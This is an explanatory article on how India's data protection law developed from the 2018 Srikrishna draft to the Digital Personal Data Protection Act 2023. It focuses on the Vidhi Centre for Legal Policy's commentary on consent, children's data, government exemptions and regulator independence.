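# The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy on India's data protection bills and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023

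## The bills, the Act and Vidhi's part in them

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the Act) is India's first general law on how companies and public bodies may handle personal data. Four drafts preceded it between 2018 and 2022. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an independent think tank based in New Delhi, helped write the 2018 draft and assessed the later texts. Its views carry weight because its people know what particular clauses were for, but they are also open to question because Vidhi has worked for the government whose bills it reviews.

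The drafts and the Act share some terms. A data principal is the person that personal data is about. A data fiduciary is the person, company or state body that decides why and how to process that data. Non-personal data is data that never related to a person, or that someone has anonymised.

### Aadhaar, Puttaswamy and the Srikrishna Committee

Debate over data protection in India grew out of Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that the government launched in 2009. Officials presented it as a way for residents to claim welfare, but schools and tax authorities soon required it too. Alok Prasanna Kumar, a co-founder of Vidhi, tells this history in an article for Global Voices and notes that much of the expansion came before any law governed the system. In 2016 Parliament passed an Aadhaar Act that Vidhi had helped the government draft. Opponents argued in court that compulsory Aadhaar violated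 the right to privacy. The government answered that the constitution contained no such right.

Nine judges of the Supreme Court rejected that answer in August 2017, in *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*. They held that the constitution protects privacy, that privacy includes control over information about oneself, and that people can assert the right against private companies as well as the state. *An Annotated Version of the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions for restricting the right: a law must exist, the state must have a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be proportionate. A ministry therefore cannot limit privacy by executive order alone, and a statute with a legitimate aim still fails the test if it intrudes further than the aim can justify.

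The judges also said that India needed a general data protection law. As the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law* points out, their judgment did not define the scope of informational privacy or create any mechanism to protect it.

That work fell to a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge. NewsClick's *Internet Rights Body IFF Calls for Greater Participation in Data Protection Bill* reports that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up the committee on 31 July 2017, some three weeks before the judgment, although Kumar describes it as the government's response to the ruling. The committee published its report and a draft law, the Personal Data Protection Bill 2018 (the 2018 draft), on 27 July 2018.

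Arghya Sengupta, Vidhi's founder and research director, sat on the committee, and Vidhi helped prepare the draft. NewsClick reports that critics faulted the committee's composition and raised conflicts of interest. Vidhi has been open about its role, citing the committee as a credential in later submissions. A note under Kumar's article discloses Vidhi's work on both the draft and the Aadhaar Act. According to the note, Kumar, a lawyer, also appeared for the Union government early in the Aadhaar litigation.

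This is a reason to discount Vidhi's views somewhat, though how much depends on the point at issue. A person who helped to write a clause can explain what it was meant to do, which an outsider has to guess, but may also be fond of the original wording. In 2022 Vidhi recommended that Parliament go back to the Srikrishna Committee's text on exempted government agencies, in a document that lists Sengupta as an author. Jairam Ramesh, an MP who dissented from the parliamentary report on the bill, had asked for the same thing, so the recommendation did not rest only on an author's attachment to the text.

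### From the 2018 draft to the Act

The ministry took comments on the 2018 draft until 10 October 2018. According to NewsClick, it published neither the comments nor its reasons for the changes it then made. The government introduced the revised version as the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019 (the 2019 bill) in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 11 December 2019. The bill kept the proposal for a Data Protection Authority, a regulator with power to make rules. PRS Legislative Research's *Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* lists the main changes from the committee's draft: the government widened its own exemptions, brought large social media companies into a class of "significant" data fiduciaries, and gave itself power to demand non-personal data from companies so that it could target services better.

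A Joint Parliamentary Committee (the Joint Committee), with members from both houses, then spent two years on the bill. PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* records that the committee, chaired by P.P. Chaudhary, tabled its report on 16 December 2021. The report included a complete redraft, the Data Protection Bill 2021 (the 2021 text). The committee dropped "personal" from the title because it wanted the law to cover non-personal data as well. Seven notes of dissent accompanied the report, most of them about the exemptions for government agencies. Civil society groups said the redraft did more for state surveillance than for privacy, while large technology companies objected to its requirements for storing data in India.

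The government withdrew the 2019 bill on 3 August 2022. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, explained in a tweet that the Joint Committee had proposed 81 amendments to a bill of 99 sections and made 12 major recommendations as well. His tweet cited the number of proposed changes but did not identify which recommendations the government disliked. Scroll.in's *Personal Data Protection Bill withdrawn after parliamentary panel recommends 81 amendments* (2022) reproduces it.

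A replacement, the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022 (the 2022 draft), followed on 18 November 2022 (Clyde & Co, *Key Takeaways*, 2022). It introduced the term "deemed consent" for situations in which the law presumes that a person has agreed. The Act, which President Droupadi Murmu signed on 11 August 2023, replaced that term with "certain legitimate uses". It also created a Data Protection Board in place of the Data Protection Authority. The Board decides complaints and imposes penalties but cannot make regulations.

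### When the Act takes effect

The Act's opening section lets the government choose when it comes into force, and set different dates for different provisions, so it did not take effect on signature. The ministry released draft rules on 3 January 2025 and the final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules that November. The Government of India issued the commencement notification, *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), alongside the final rules; a compliance vendor, Mynd Solution, reproduces it on its website. The notification brings the Act into force in three stages.

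| Due date | Provisions of the Act | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Sections 2, 18 to 26, 35 and 38 to 43, with parts of 1 and 44 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, the power to make rules |
| Mid-November 2026 | Sections 6(9) and 27(1)(d) | Registration of consent managers, the intermediaries through which people give and withdraw consent |
| Mid-May 2027 | Sections 3 to 5 and 7 to 17, the rest of 6 and 27, and the remaining provisions | Notice and consent, duties, rights, exemptions, penalties |

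Sources differ by a day on the date from which the stages are counted. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* dates the Gazette publication to 13 November 2025. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* dates it to 14 November, and so gives 14 May 2027 for the last stage.

A larger discrepancy concerns which sections took effect immediately. *Short title and commencement*, an annotated extract from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), includes every section from 35 to 43 in the first batch. The notification leaves out sections 36 and 37, which allow the government to call for information and issue directions, so those powers take effect only in the last stage.

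The Board has existed in law since November 2025, with provision for four members, but most of the duties it is meant to enforce begin in 2027. *Dawn of India's new privacy era*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that the minister, Vaishnaw, intended to seek an amendment to shorten the transition.

### What Vidhi published, and when

Vidhi appears to have published no formal comment on the 2019 bill while the Joint Committee was at work. Its own list of submissions and working papers includes none from those years, only work on related subjects such as police use of facial recognition and trusts for managing non-personal data. The list does include evidence to parliamentary committees on land acquisition and biodiversity. It is weak evidence that Vidhi made no comment, however, because it also omits a submission on data protection that Vidhi made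 in 2025.

Vidhi published more after the Joint Committee reported. On 8 January 2022, about three weeks after the report, it released *Referencer on the JPC's recommendations for the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (Goyal, Somayajula and colleagues, 2022; "the Referencer"), a table of responses to each of the committee's recommendations. Its six authors included Sengupta and Ameen Jauhar, who led Vidhi's technology law team.

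In February the same team began a series of working papers called "The PDP Bill 2019 – the Hits & the Misses". The first, *Retaining Informational Privacy in the Age of Emerging Technology* (Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, 2022), covered artificial intelligence and connected devices. In March, Jauhar (2022) took up the same subject under his own name in *Privacy concerns with emerging technology and their redressal through PDP Bill*, an article for the legal news site Bar and Bench. *Safeguarding Children's Informational Privacy in India* (Goyal, 2022), a long study of children's data, followed in April. It compared the rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, China and Singapore, and ended with a list of priorities for India's Data Protection Authority, which Parliament never created.

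Vidhi seems to have issued no statement on the withdrawal. The announcement for Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Panel Discussion on Algorithmic Accountability and Personal Data Protection* (2022), held on 29 August, 26 days after the withdrawal, still described the series on the 2019 bill as ongoing. The event marked a new paper in that series, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Ensuring Coherence between Personal Data Protection and Algorithmic Accountability*.

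Ravindran, Somayajula, Goyal and Jauhar wrote Vidhi's detailed comments for the ministry's consultation on the 2022 draft. The comments covered definitions, grounds for processing, deemed consent, rights and duties, the proposed Board and the exemptions. Three of the four had also worked on the Referencer. By 2025 the staff had changed. Chaudhuri, Ahmed, Pareek and Kahaan Mehta, none of whom had co-written the Referencer, wrote the rule-by-rule submission on the draft rules.

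Vidhi states its institutional positions in the Referencer and the two submissions, which are written on its behalf. The working papers also carry its name, but a paper like Goyal's develops one researcher's argument. Newspaper articles and quotations express individuals' own views. The distinction matters most for Kumar, a Vidhi co-founder whose criticism is blunter than anything in the Referencer. Kumar said in Deccan Herald's *Glaring gaps, missing pieces in draft data protection bill* that European law checks state surveillance in a way the 2022 draft did not, and later wrote in Global Voices that India had missed its opportunity "quite spectacularly". Vidhi did not put these opinions to the ministry as its own.

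Vidhi labels the Referencer and Goyal's paper "non-commissioned", meaning that no client ordered them, but it does take commissions from ministries. Sunetra Ravindran, who is named first on the 2022 submission, mainly handles such projects and has worked with the ministry that wrote the draft. A purely outside critic would not have this relationship, though nothing suggests that it softened the submission's comments.

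### How the Referencer works

The Referencer is a table of 93 rows, one for each of the Joint Committee's recommendations. (The minister's 81 amendments and 12 major recommendations also add up to 93.) Each row identifies the matching clause of the 2021 text, summarises the recommendation, and gives one of four verdicts with reasons.

| Verdict | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Agree | 31 |
| Differ | 33 |
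| Partially agree | 16 |
| No comment | 13 |

The review is less hostile than its most common answer, "differ", suggests, because about half of the 33 disagreements are either one repeated objection or largely complaints about drafting. Eight object to putting non-personal data in the bill, a point Goyal and colleagues had to repeat wherever the committee had amended a clause to include it. About nine more are largely about drafting. For example, the committee wanted to add "non-government organization" to the definition of a data fiduciary, and they replied that the definition already covered every kind of legal entity and that Indian law did not define the phrase. They also rejected a reference to a statutory media regulator because no such body existed. That leaves roughly sixteen substantive disagreements, though another reader might classify a few differently.

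The table's labels are also sometimes inconsistent. One "partially agree" is for a proposal to treat social media companies as publishers and hold them responsible for posts from unverified accounts, but both numbered points in the explanation begin "We differ". The verdicts on hardware are in tension. Goyal and colleagues opposed a separate certification process for hardware manufacturers because they thought such security concerns belong in the Information Technology Act 2000. Some fifty rows later they agreed, without giving reasons, to a framework for testing and certifying hardware under the data protection bill.

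Vidhi did not always want more protection for the data principal than the Joint Committee did. The 2019 bill required every data fiduciary to write a policy on building privacy into its systems, but only those the regulator selected had to have the policy certified. The committee proposed that every fiduciary should need certification unless exempt. Vidhi objected that this would make compliance tedious and hamper business. The committee also proposed that companies should no longer be able to cite trade secrets to refuse a person's right to move their data to another service. Vidhi wanted to keep a narrow exception, defined by regulations so that a company could not refuse merely by claiming that a trade secret was involved.

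In other rows, the worry was that a safeguard would fail. The committee wanted each company's data protection officer to be a senior manager, such as the chief executive or finance chief. Goyal and colleagues thought this would create a conflict of interest, since the officer must sometimes insist on compliance even when it reduces profit. They suggested that the officer should have the qualifications and perks of a senior manager without being one.

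Perhaps the most useful part of the Referencer is its clause-by-clause comparison of the Joint Committee's report with the redrafted bill, which identifies recommendations that the committee made but left out of its own bill. The committee recommended a way for children to renew their consent on reaching adulthood, and a log of all data breaches that the regulator would review periodically, but neither appeared in the relevant clauses of the 2021 text.

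## Consent and processing without consent

Every version of India's data protection law since 2018 has allowed data fiduciaries to use personal data only if the data principal consents or the use is on a list of purposes that need no consent. JURIST's *India’s Data Protection Act Is More About the Processing of Personal Data* (2023) describes consent as the Act's rule in principle and the listed purposes as its exceptions. In the Referencer, Goyal and colleagues commented on the 2021 text's provisions for both. Parliament later rewrote nearly every clause they discussed, and most of the replacements are not yet in force.

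### Purpose

The *Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* barred anyone from processing personal data except for a "specific, clear and lawful purpose". The Joint Committee thought that phrasing the clause as a prohibition gave it a negative connotation. Its replacement made processing subject to the law and the rules under it, but dropped the words "specific, clear and lawful". Goyal and colleagues objected that this would probably lower the legal standard of protection. They proposed a positively phrased clause that kept those words and added a duty to process data fairly, reasonably and with respect for privacy.

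Almost all of their wording came from the 2018 draft, which Vidhi had helped to write. One clause of that draft imposed the duty of fairness, and the next limited processing to purposes that were "clear, specific and lawful". People who had consented would have lost little from the committee's change, because other clauses still tied processing to the purpose they had agreed to. The adjectives mattered more where a public body or an employer could process data without consent.

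The Government of India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* leaves that gap. Section 4 requires a "lawful purpose", which it defines as any purpose the law does not expressly forbid, so a purpose as vague as "improving operations" would qualify. Section 6(1) is much stricter, but it applies only to consent. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the purpose stated in the notice. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app whose user agrees to share her phone contacts. The app does not need the contacts to provide telemedicine, so her consent does not cover them.

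### Refusing and withdrawing consent

The 2019 bill prohibited businesses from making a service conditional on consent to processing that the service did not need. The Joint Committee wanted to add that a business could not deny a service because of a person's choice. Goyal and colleagues saw no clear value in this addition. They argued that a service cannot run without the data it depends on, and that the existing clause already protected people who withheld any other data.

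The Act has no equivalent clause. Instead, it limits the effect of consent, so the telemedicine app may ask for a user's contacts, but her agreement gives it no right to use them. It is less clear whether the app can refuse to serve her if she declines. The words "free" and "unconditional" suggest that it cannot, but the Act does not prohibit refusal expressly, whereas the 2019 bill did.

Under the 2018 draft, people who withdrew consent to processing that a contract required had to bear "all legal consequences". The 2019 bill applied the same rule to anyone who withdrew consent "without any valid reason", whether or not there was a contract. The Joint Committee then removed the word "legal". Goyal and colleagues wanted it restored because, without it, a company could also make the person bear monetary costs.

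The word "legal" might have protected people less than supposed, because damages for breach of contract are both a legal and a monetary consequence. Firstpost's *Data protection bill series standard of consent and processing of data*, written about the 2018 draft, had already called the clause confusing and the phrase very broad. At best, "legal" would have limited a company to claims that a court would recognise.

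Section 6(5) of the Act follows the committee in making the data principal bear "the consequences of the withdrawal", with no qualifier. It also drops the reference to a valid reason, so nobody has to justify withdrawing, but people with a valid reason now bear the consequences too. In the Act's illustration, a customer withdraws consent after paying for an online order. The shop may stop taking new orders from her but must still deliver the goods. Loss of future service is the only consequence in the example, but the section doesn't rule out a fee.

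IT for Change's *ITFC DPDP Bill Submission* (2022) proposed instead that data fiduciaries should bear the costs when people withdraw consent. Vidhi still accepted that people who withdrew without a valid reason should face the legal consequences.

### State bodies and employers

Clause 12 of the 2019 bill allowed processing without consent where it was necessary to provide a state service or benefit, issue a licence, comply with a law or court order, or respond to an emergency. A separate clause required any fiduciary that passed on data and later found it inaccurate to take reasonable steps to tell the recipient. The Joint Committee proposed an exception where telling the recipient might prejudice processing under clause 12. Goyal and colleagues opposed the exception, arguing that processing without consent need not be covert and that the state must still give people notice. They also argued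 that the state's data must be accurate because its decisions can affect people seriously.

They overstated the notice requirement. The 2019 bill already excused a fiduciary from giving notice whenever notice would substantially prejudice processing under clause 12, including processing for ordinary state services. The 2018 draft had allowed this only for emergencies.

The Act protects notice even less. Section 5 requires notice only alongside a request for consent, so the Act itself does not require it from a state body that relies on one of the listed uses. Government policy can set standards for benefit schemes, and those could include notice. The Act protects accuracy more firmly. Section 8(3) requires every fiduciary, public or private, to ensure that data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to disclose the data to another fiduciary or use it for a decision affecting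 the person. The Act drops the committee's exception, but it also drops the duty to alert recipients to errors.

People also have few ways to enforce that accuracy. Sections 11 and 12 give them the right to see and correct data only if they consented to the fiduciary processing it or provided it voluntarily. If a ministry uses a person's records under another law, the Act gives that person no right to ask what the records contain.

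Vidhi and the Joint Committee also agreed that processing should be limited to what the person would reasonably expect. The committee made clause 12 subject to the bill's general limits on the purposes of processing, and Goyal and colleagues supported this because they read it as confining state agencies to purposes that people would reasonably expect. The committee also thought that employers should not have "unbridled freedom" over staff data and proposed the same test for them, and Vidhi agreed without giving reasons.

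The Act contains neither limit. In one of its illustrations, a pregnant woman enrols in a maternity benefits programme, and the government may then use her data to decide whether she qualifies for any other benefit listed in the rules. She may welcome this, but her expectations are not relevant under section 7. Employers have even more room. The 2019 bill excluded sensitive data, such as health and biometric records, from its employment ground, and let employers rely on that ground only where consent was inappropriate or would take disproportionate effort. Section 7(i) of the Act has neither restriction, and covers "the purposes of employment" and protecting the employer from loss or liability.

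The 2019 bill allowed processing without consent only if it was "necessary" for the listed purpose. Section 7 of the 2023 Act drops that condition and allows processing "for" the purpose, though State bodies must still satisfy the proportionality test in *Puttaswamy*.

### From deemed consent to "certain legitimate uses"

The 2022 draft, which came between the 2019 bill and the Act, included deemed consent. Under its clause 8, as quoted in CUTS's *Data Protection Bill*, a person "is deemed to have given consent" if the processing is necessary in one of nine listed situations. The Leaflet's *Data Protection Bill, 2022* traces the idea to Singapore. Under the draft, taking part voluntarily could count as consent without any express statement. *What is left of consent when it is deemed consent*, an academic paper, found deemed consent hard to reconcile with data protection and recommended changes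 based on the law in the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore.

The published summary of Vidhi's 2022 submission, by Ravindran and colleagues, calls deemed consent a "newly created concept" but does not state whether Vidhi supported it.

"Certain legitimate uses" is a more accurate term than "deemed consent" because it does not describe the absence of consent as consent. The list of situations in which data can be processed without consent also changed, although EY's *Deemed consent* presents the new term as another name for the same thing.

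| Use of data | 2019 bill | 2022 draft | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State services and benefits | Allowed if necessary | Deemed consent | Allowed for those the rules list, with conditions |
| Employment | Allowed if necessary, except for sensitive data | Deemed consent | Allowed |
| Data that a person volunteers | Not listed | Deemed consent | Allowed unless the person objects |
| Credit scoring | Allowed if the regulator approved it | Deemed consent | Not listed |
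| Fraud prevention | Allowed if the regulator approved it | Deemed consent | Not listed, but preventing offences is exempt |
| Preventing false statements of fact | Not listed | Deemed consent | Not listed |

Of the Act's grounds for processing data without consent, the one for volunteered data is closest to the earlier idea of deemed consent. In the Act's example, a customer gives a pharmacy her details and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use them to send it. Sections 11 and 12 refer to this as "consent", so she keeps her rights to see and correct the data.

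Processing data without consent for state services has a better justification than the phrase "deemed consent" suggested. PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* explains that the Srikrishna Committee thought consent was meaningless where the state was the only provider of something a person needed, since that person could not freely refuse. It also points out that the 2022 draft covered commercial services, so a state-owned bank could skip consent while its private competitors could not. The Act narrows this ground. The rules must list the service, and either the person must have consented earlier to the state's use of the data for some benefit or the data must come from a database that the government has notified. A neighbouring clause allows processing without consent for any function of the state under any law and has none of these conditions.

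### A borrower withdraws consent

Suppose a woman takes out a loan through an app and consents to its use of her bank statements and repayment record. Halfway through the term she withdraws consent, although she has not missed a payment.

Under the 2019 bill, a borrower's bank statements are sensitive data, so a lending app needs her explicit consent to process them. If she withdraws it, the app needs another ground. Clause 14 lets the regulator allow processing without consent for "reasonable purposes", including debt recovery and credit scoring. If the regulator has allowed these, the lender can continue processing her data for them. Otherwise it may have to wait for a dispute, since PRS Legislative Research lists legal proceedings among the bill's other grounds. If she had no valid reason to withdraw, she also faces the legal consequences, such as a claim that she has broken the loan agreement.

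The 2021 text instead refers to consequences in general. On Vidhi's reading, this could let the lender impose a monetary cost on her, such as a charge for withdrawing consent.

Under the Act, an app's user can withdraw her consent without giving a reason, and withdrawing must be about as easy as consenting was. The app must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time and erase it, unless a law requires or authorises it to continue. The app cannot continue because it needs the data to perform a contract. *Your contract is not a consent form* (Economic Laws Practice, 2026) explains that the Act deliberately omits contractual necessity as a ground for processing. The app also cannot keep scoring her credit on the basis of deemed consent, which *Examining ‘Deemed Consent’ for credit-scoring under India’s draft data protection law* (Shukla, 2023) identified in the 2022 draft.

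Section 17 gives the lender some protection. It exempts processing that is necessary to enforce a legal right or claim, and lets financial institutions look into the assets of borrowers who default. But this borrower is paying on time, and it is unclear whether calculating her next instalment or sending her a reminder counts as enforcing a claim. The shopping illustration suggests that a transaction already under way can continue, but that customer had paid and was waiting for her goods, whereas this borrower has received her loan and still owes money. Vidhi's concern about monetary costs is most realistic here, because the lender might be able to demand the whole balance at once, depending on the contract and on how widely a court reads "consequences".

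### The case for more grounds

Some lawyers think the Act relies too much on consent. In *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 – The Inconspicuous Absence of Legitimate Interest*, Mitra argues for a residual ground of "legitimate interest" in place of a closed list. European law has such a ground, which lets a company process data for its own reasonable purposes unless the person's interests outweigh them. Sudersan, a lawyer at Poovayya & Co, warns that constant requests for consent cause fatigue and can leave people with less privacy. In *Addressing the White Elephant in the Room*, Menon and Karanth cite a 2008 estimate that reading every privacy policy word for word would cost the United States more than $781 billion a year.

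This partly answers Vidhi's arguments. If people do not read notices, another notice when the state processes their data will directly protect few of them, although journalists and courts can still use it. If lenders could rely on contractual necessity, they would not have to process data for an ongoing loan on the basis of consent that the borrower can withdraw, so the argument about who bears the consequences of withdrawal would seldom arise.

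But Vidhi was not defending a law based only on consent. The 2018 draft already contained the "reasonable purposes" ground, and the Referencer did not comment on the Joint Committee's drafting changes to it. That ground resembled legitimate interest, except that the regulator decided in advance which purposes qualified. The regulator had to weigh the company's interest, the public interest, the difficulty of getting consent, people's reasonable expectations and the effect on their rights. The Act does not give a regulator or anyone else the power to make such rules.

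*The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that section 7 is already a substantial and neglected exception to consent. Both criticisms are fair, because section 7 gives the state and employers broad exceptions but leaves a private company dealing with its customers little to rely on beyond consent and the data they volunteer.

### Children

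The 2019 bill classified services directed at children, or those that process large volumes of children's data, as "guardian data fiduciaries". The bill barred these services from profiling or tracking children, targeting advertising at them, or processing their data in any other way that could cause significant harm. The Joint Committee proposed to abolish the class and put the same duties on everyone. Goyal and colleagues warned that every online service would then have to verify its users' ages before processing their data. They wanted special duties for services aimed at children. For services that children use only incidentally, they thought parental consent would be enough, depending on the harm involved.

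Their warning was sound, but abolishing the class did not cause the problem. The 2019 bill already required every data fiduciary, in the class or not, to verify a child's age and obtain a parent's consent. It did let the regulator adjust the verification method to the amount of children's data and the risk of harm, so a low-risk site might have had to do very little. The committee's change extended only the ban on tracking and advertising.

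Vidhi also defended the duty to act in the "best interests of the child". The committee feared that the phrase gave companies too much leeway and preferred to refer to the child's rights. Goyal and colleagues replied that the phrase expresses a fundamental principle of children's law and appears in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which India has joined.

Section 9 of the Act departs from Vidhi's position on both points. It has no guardian class, and every fiduciary must obtain verifiable parental consent and avoid tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising unless the government grants an exemption. It forbids processing that is likely to have a "detrimental effect on the well-being of a child" rather than requiring processing to be in the child's best interests, so a service can meet the standard without benefiting the child.

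Exemptions restore some of the distinction that Vidhi wanted. Economic Laws Practice's *Processing of children's personal data under the DPDP Act* (2025) describes the exemptions in the 2025 rules, which cover particular organisations and purposes. A school's transport provider, for example, may track children's location for their safety. The government can also lower the age threshold for a service whose processing is "verifiably safe".

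Commentators still disagree about whether the whole internet will need age checks. The rules let a service confirm a parent's identity and age from records it already holds or through an authorised digital token. According to The Secretariat's *Holes In Digital Data Protection Rules*, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, observed that neither the Act nor the draft rules expressly required companies to verify users' ages. But CCG Delhi's *Parental consent is a conundrum for online child safety* argues that parental consent cannot work until a service knows which users are children. A company that relies on users to declare their age risks processing a child's data unlawfully if the child lies, so cautious companies have a reason to check everyone's age.

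The age limit of 18 makes the problem larger. IAPP's *Scroll, swipe, shield* compares it with a range of 13 to 16 in the European Union and 13 in the United States. According to PRS Legislative Research, the Srikrishna Committee thought 18 might be too high for a child's development but kept it to match the age at which Indians can make contracts.

People connected with Vidhi, writing in a personal capacity, have since criticised section 9 more strongly than the Referencer criticised its predecessor. Chaudhuri (2024), in *The Parent Knows Best*, called it overly paternalistic to assume that children can never judge their own interests, and argued that a parent's refusal could interfere with a child's rights to education and information. Chaudhuri later co-wrote Vidhi's 2025 submission on the draft rules.

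Menon and Karanth, two law students, argue in a guest post on Vidhi's blog that a law meant to minimise data collection will lead platforms to collect identity documents from whole families. The post has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect Vidhi's views. They say a 17-year-old seeking help with reproductive or mental health would need permission from a parent who might be the reason she needs help. They also object that the Act and rules require a guardian's consent for disabled people who have a lawful guardian, even when the person can make the decision alone. The 2019 bill's clause on parental consent covered only children.

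## Government exemptions and the independence of the regulator

A public body that can process data without consent may still have to keep the data secure and accurate. An exemption removes some or all of those duties. Parliament's drafts differed most over who could grant an exemption.

### One agency under four texts

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to collect the phone records and travel bookings of everyone who attended a series of protests.

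Under section 42 of the 2018 draft, the agency would have needed a law made by Parliament that authorised the processing and set a procedure for it. The processing also had to be necessary for the security of the State and proportionate to that aim, much as *Puttaswamy* requires. Security was the only ground, so fear of disorder at the protests would not have been enough. An agency that met these conditions was exempt from most of the draft but still had to process data fairly and reasonably and keep it secure.

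Requiring a statute would have seriously constrained the government. No Act of Parliament established the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, although laws authorise particular methods such as interception. Collecting travel bookings in bulk might have required new legislation.

Clause 35 of the 2019 bill let the central government exempt any government agency from any or all of the bill by an order with written reasons, if it considered this "necessary or expedient". The grounds now included India's sovereignty and integrity, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to certain offences. Surveillance of protesters could fall under public order. An exempted agency would have to follow whatever safeguards and oversight the government prescribed, but the bill set no minimum.

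The 2021 text kept this power and added that the agency's procedure must be "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate". The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the new words governed only the procedure, not the decision to exempt. The government could still have exempted the agency because doing so was expedient, as long as the agency then followed a fair procedure.

Section 17(2)(a) of the Act lets the central government exempt an agency by naming it in a notification. The grounds are nearly the same as in the 2019 bill, but the Act drops the bill's requirement that the government record its reasons and prescribe safeguards and oversight. The exemption also covers the central government's own processing of any data the agency gives it. If the agency passed a list of protesters to a central ministry, the Act would not restrict what the ministry did with the list.

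The Act is more transparent than the 2019 bill in one respect, because the government must publish exemption notifications in the Official Gazette, whereas clause 35 of the bill required only an order. But section 41, which requires the government to lay certain notifications before Parliament, does not cover exemption notifications.

It is also unclear how much of a named agency's work is exempt. The phrase "in the interests of" national security and the other grounds could describe the processing, in which case the agency's payroll would still be subject to the Act. Or it could describe the government's reason for naming the agency, and then everything the agency does with personal data would be exempt. Either way, the agency remains bound by the constitution, so a protester could still sue for breach of privacy. But they would first have to find out about the surveillance, and the Act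 would give them no right to ask about it.

### Vidhi's view of the exemptions

People at Vidhi criticised clause 35 before the institution did. *Personal Data Protection Bill* (2021), which Vidhi lists among its published opinions, appeared in News18 on 16 December 2021, the day the Joint Committee tabled its report. The article accepted that states need exemptions to carry out certain functions, but objected to how much the bill exempted.

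Trishee Goyal, who co-wrote the Referencer, told The Telegraph, an Indian newspaper, that the bill's exemptions were wider than those in the Srikrishna Committee's draft. Goyal mentioned the controversy over Pegasus, spyware reportedly used against Indian journalists and politicians, and thought the exemptions could stall the bill and lead to constitutional challenges. Such challenges did follow, but against the Act. It is less clear whether the exemptions helped stall the bill, since the minister attributed its withdrawal to the number of proposed amendments.

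Vidhi gave its institutional position in January 2022, when Goyal and colleagues wrote that the 2019 bill had given exempted agencies "carte blanche". They considered the 2021 wording an improvement but still inadequate, because it did not require exempt agencies to keep data secure or process it fairly and reasonably. They recommended the Srikrishna Committee's text instead, as Jairam Ramesh had in his dissent.

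Vidhi exaggerated slightly in calling clause 35 "carte blanche", because the clause required written reasons and some form of safeguards. Vidhi's explanation also omitted the strongest protection in the 2018 draft, the requirement that Parliament pass a law, though adopting that draft would have restored it. The Act has since moved further from Vidhi's position and places fewer constraints on exempted agencies than clause 35 would have.

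### The government's defence

In its explanatory note to the 2022 draft, the ministry argued that national and public interests sometimes outweigh an individual's interest. Few critics dispute this, and the News18 article accepted it. If an agency had to notify a suspect, its investigation could fail, and an agency without a founding statute might have to stop work until Parliament passed one.

These arguments support an exemption, but they do not explain why the Act dropped the requirements for written reasons and oversight. An agency can give written reasons and accept oversight without alerting the people it is watching. The statement of objects and reasons that the Government of India published with the 2023 bill does not explain the change either. It mentions the need to process data for lawful purposes, but not exemptions for security agencies.

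### Exemptions for other state bodies

Police forces and tax authorities can benefit from section 17 without a notification. Section 17(1)(c) exempts processing "in the interest of" preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting any offence or breach of any law, however minor. Unlike some neighbouring exemptions, such as the one for courts, it does not require the processing to be "necessary". The 2018 draft required a statute, necessity and proportionality for this exemption too.

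A police force relying on this exemption must still take reasonable security precautions, unlike an intelligence agency exempted by notification, but it does not have to report data breaches. If it leaked witnesses' addresses from an investigation file, the Act would not require it to tell the witnesses.

Section 17(4) exempts every state body from the Act's duties to erase data. It also exempts them from correcting data on request if the processing does not involve a decision affecting the person. Section 17(5) is broader, allowing the central government, for five years after the Act's commencement, to declare that any provision does not apply to any data fiduciary, public or private, for a period it chooses. The subsection lists no grounds for doing so.

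### Vidhi's case for an independent regulator

The regulator would oversee public bodies that had no exemption, so its independence from the government would matter most when it investigated them. Under the 2019 bill, the Data Protection Authority would have had to follow government directions only on questions of policy. The Joint Committee wanted it to follow them on all matters, which could have let a minister order it to drop a case against a ministry.

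Goyal and colleagues replied that a regulator needs an arm's-length relationship with the government, especially when it supervises many government bodies. They pointed out that the statutes for India's telecoms, competition and securities regulators allow the government to issue binding directions only on questions of policy. This was a modest request for the usual Indian arrangement. That arrangement offers less protection than it might seem, because the same statutes give the government the final say on what counts as policy.

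Vidhi also wanted to hold senior officials responsible. Under the 2019 bill, if a government department committed an offence, its head was liable. The Joint Committee proposed that the head instead hold an internal inquiry to identify the person responsible, because it feared that personal liability would slow decisions in departments that handle large amounts of data. Goyal and colleagues thought the amount of data was a reason for more care. They noted that the bill already allowed the guilty officer to be punished, so the change would only protect the head.

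The Referencer argued that the original clause made department heads accountable for data security, but the clause was much narrower. As the Referencer noted elsewhere, the 2019 bill had only one criminal penalty, for re-identifying people from anonymised data, so a department head whose staff left a database unprotected would not have faced prosecution under the clause.

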